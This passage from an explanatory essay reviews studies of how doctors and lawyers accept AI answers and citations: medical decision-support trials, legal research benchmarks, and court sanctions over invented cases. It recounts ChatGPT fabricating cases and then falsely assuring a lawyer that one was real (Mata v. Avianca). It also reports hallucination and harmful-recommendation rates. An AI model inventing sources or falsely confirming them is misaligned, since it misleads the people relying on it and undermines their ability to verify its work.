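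These groups are small, so the true rate behind 8 of 23 (34.8%) could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so one who already had doubts and found that answer plausible might have been more likely both to call a passage supportive and to switch. Chanda and colleagues propose separating these explanations with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic or contradict them.

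The physicians' habit of deferring to supported answers was also fairly sensible. When a citation seemed supportive and only one of the two, physician or CORA, was initially right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases. When no citation seemed supportive, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 such cases, but the physicians mostly kept their own wrong answers. Accepting CORA's answer every time would have given an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% the physicians reached. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would have given 94.0%.

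The citations failed as a check on CORA's errors. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and that physicians saw a supportive citation in half of them. This is a stronger reason for concern than the one Chanda and colleagues give, which is that abandoning a right answer is more dangerous than keeping a wrong one. Their ranking is debatable, since the patient gets the wrong treatment either way.

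Chanda and colleagues suggest that many of these passages matched the topic, such as the right disease or drug, but did not establish the answer. A wrong or outdated source, like the hospital's 2021 guideline, can support a wrong answer, although they write that no source truly could have.

The study can't show whether an edition date would help physicians catch such errors, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook to keep reputation from influencing the ratings.

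### Other explanations for doctors

Explaining bad advice to doctors may not undo its harm. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, with or without an image highlighting the areas that had influenced the model. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the images and by 9.1 with them. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite this result as a reason to test both whether a plausible second opinion is correct and how it affects doctors.

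A newer experiment at first seems to contradict it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

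Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find GPT-4's errors, but their detailed results don't support this well. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with little or no explanation. Part of the gain from reasoning probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. In cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

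The list of five diagnoses did worst, with radiologists following a wrong first entry 63% to 80% of the time. A list of alternatives may therefore not work like the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and those in the lists may have been more convincing.

Some studies measure how doctors rate the systems. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a RAG system that quotes guidelines, on ten cancer cases. They rated UroBot higher for correct recommendations (73% versus 50%) and for sources they could verify (84% versus 35%). UroBot differed from ChatGPT in more than its citations, so the trial can't isolate their effect. The published summary doesn't report any test of whether urologists rejected wrong advice.

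*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians trust a cancer recommendation more when software checks it fact by fact. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) found that doctors rated a model as more reliable after reading how its developers had validated it, but most couldn't then describe the validation.

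The documents may provide much of the benefit by themselves. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians write treatment plans for difficult cases and scored how fully each plan met an expert panel's requirements. Plans scored 53.4 out of 100 when physicians worked alone, 61.1 with retrieved reference material, and 66.3 with an AI assistant that used the same library. The reference material alone therefore produced about 60% of the improvement seen with the assistant. A hospital worried about persuasive wrong answers could start with a good search tool.

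### In working clinics

Doctors in experiments work from tidy written cases with no patients waiting. The best evidence from live care comes from 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult uses an OpenAI model to read the officers' notes and warn them of possible mistakes.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. Hallucinations appeared in 3.4% of the encounters, often as wrongly expanded abbreviations or drug names. The tool gave harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the encounters, so they seem to have ignored much of the good advice, even though they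 accepted more than half of the harmful advice.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that nearly half of the harmful recommendations concerned unsuitable medication, and that follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The tool also helped clinicians remove a risk from their original notes in 118 encounters.

The same group then ran a randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1,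 which would mean no effect. Reviewers did judge the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes to be better.

Experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. When clinicians did not follow the advice, the experts considered that decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Too little reliance was therefore a bigger problem in this sample than too much. This is easy to miss in laboratory studies with many planted errors.

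An alert could still help by prompting the clinician to examine the patient. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart murmur that she would otherwise have missed. She didn't have to rely on the model alone, because she heard the murmur through her own stethoscope and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Other health workers have been more willing to change their plans. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that staff at two clinics in Nigeria changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after feedback from a language model. This shows that staff relied heavily on the feedback, but not whether the new prescriptions were better.

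### Error rates of legal research tools

The first preregistered test of legal research tools that retrieve real cases found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Vendors had sold such tools with the promise that retrieval prevents invented cases. The tested versions, which are now old, hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

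A newer test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law. All four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi (2025) reported in a press release that it was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the tools had more trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions.

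These results do not show an improvement on the earlier ones, because the questions, scoring and products all differ. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the industry's products perform. Even at 80% accuracy, a lawyer would have to find the one answer in five that is wrong.

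Neither test measured what lawyers do with the answers. The closest experiment is a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues. In it, 127 law students completed legal tasks with and without AI. Work done with Vincent AI, a legal RAG tool, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no legal database, contained somewhat more. This suggests that retrieval helps, but students who know they are in a study may check answers more carefully than lawyers working to a deadline.

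### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and must be much larger now. Many involve people representing themselves, but lawyers account for a large share. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about nine in ten of the firms were solo or small practices. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only the inventions that courts noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

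Checking an AI's answer can fail when the user asks the same AI to confirm it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early American case, a New York lawyer filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, involved large firms and commercial legal tools. One lawyer used AI to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge handling the dispute discovered the errors when the arguments interested him and he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

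Some judges have since gone further than fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, also from 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not been enough to deter others.

### Why nobody looks up the citation

Surprisingly many lawyers don't check whether the cases they cite exist, even though looking one up takes only minutes. One reason is that checking takes time on every brief and usually finds no invented cases, while lawyers are rarely penalized for skipping it. If one citation in 50 were invented and each took three minutes to look up, a lawyer would spend two and a half hours, on average, to find one invented case.

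This gets worse when people share the work. In the *Lacey* case, each firm could assume that the other had done the checking. In an English case from the same year, a solicitor relied on his own client's research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. A citation with a name, a court and a date normally means that somebody has read the case, but a language model can produce all three when nobody has.

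*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. A lawyer, for example, can easily confirm that a cited case exists but may have to read forty pages to confirm that it supports the argument.

Software can do the easy checks, such as looking up every citation in a legal database before a lawyer sees the draft. This would catch most invented cases at almost no cost. A hospital's software could confirm that section 4 exists, contains the figure 500 mg and comes from the latest edition. The pharmacist could then use the time saved to judge whether the passage applies to this patient.

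Requiring users to check sources does not make their judgments reliable. Lawyers often fail to open the source. CORA's physicians read the passages and had to judge every citation before they could continue, but apparent support for wrong answers still led them to abandon right ones.

### Little evidence from finance

No published experiment like CORA's seems to have measured how often loan officers, analysts or auditors accept a language model's wrong answers with and without explanations. Finance also lacks an equivalent of Charlotin's database. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up every citation in a brief, but a false figure in an internal credit memo may never reach anyone who would gain from finding the error.

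A bank wouldn't learn much by waiting for results either. Bad loans can take years to default, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It would need to plant errors in invented loan files and count how many of those errors its staff accept, much as the hospital would with doses.
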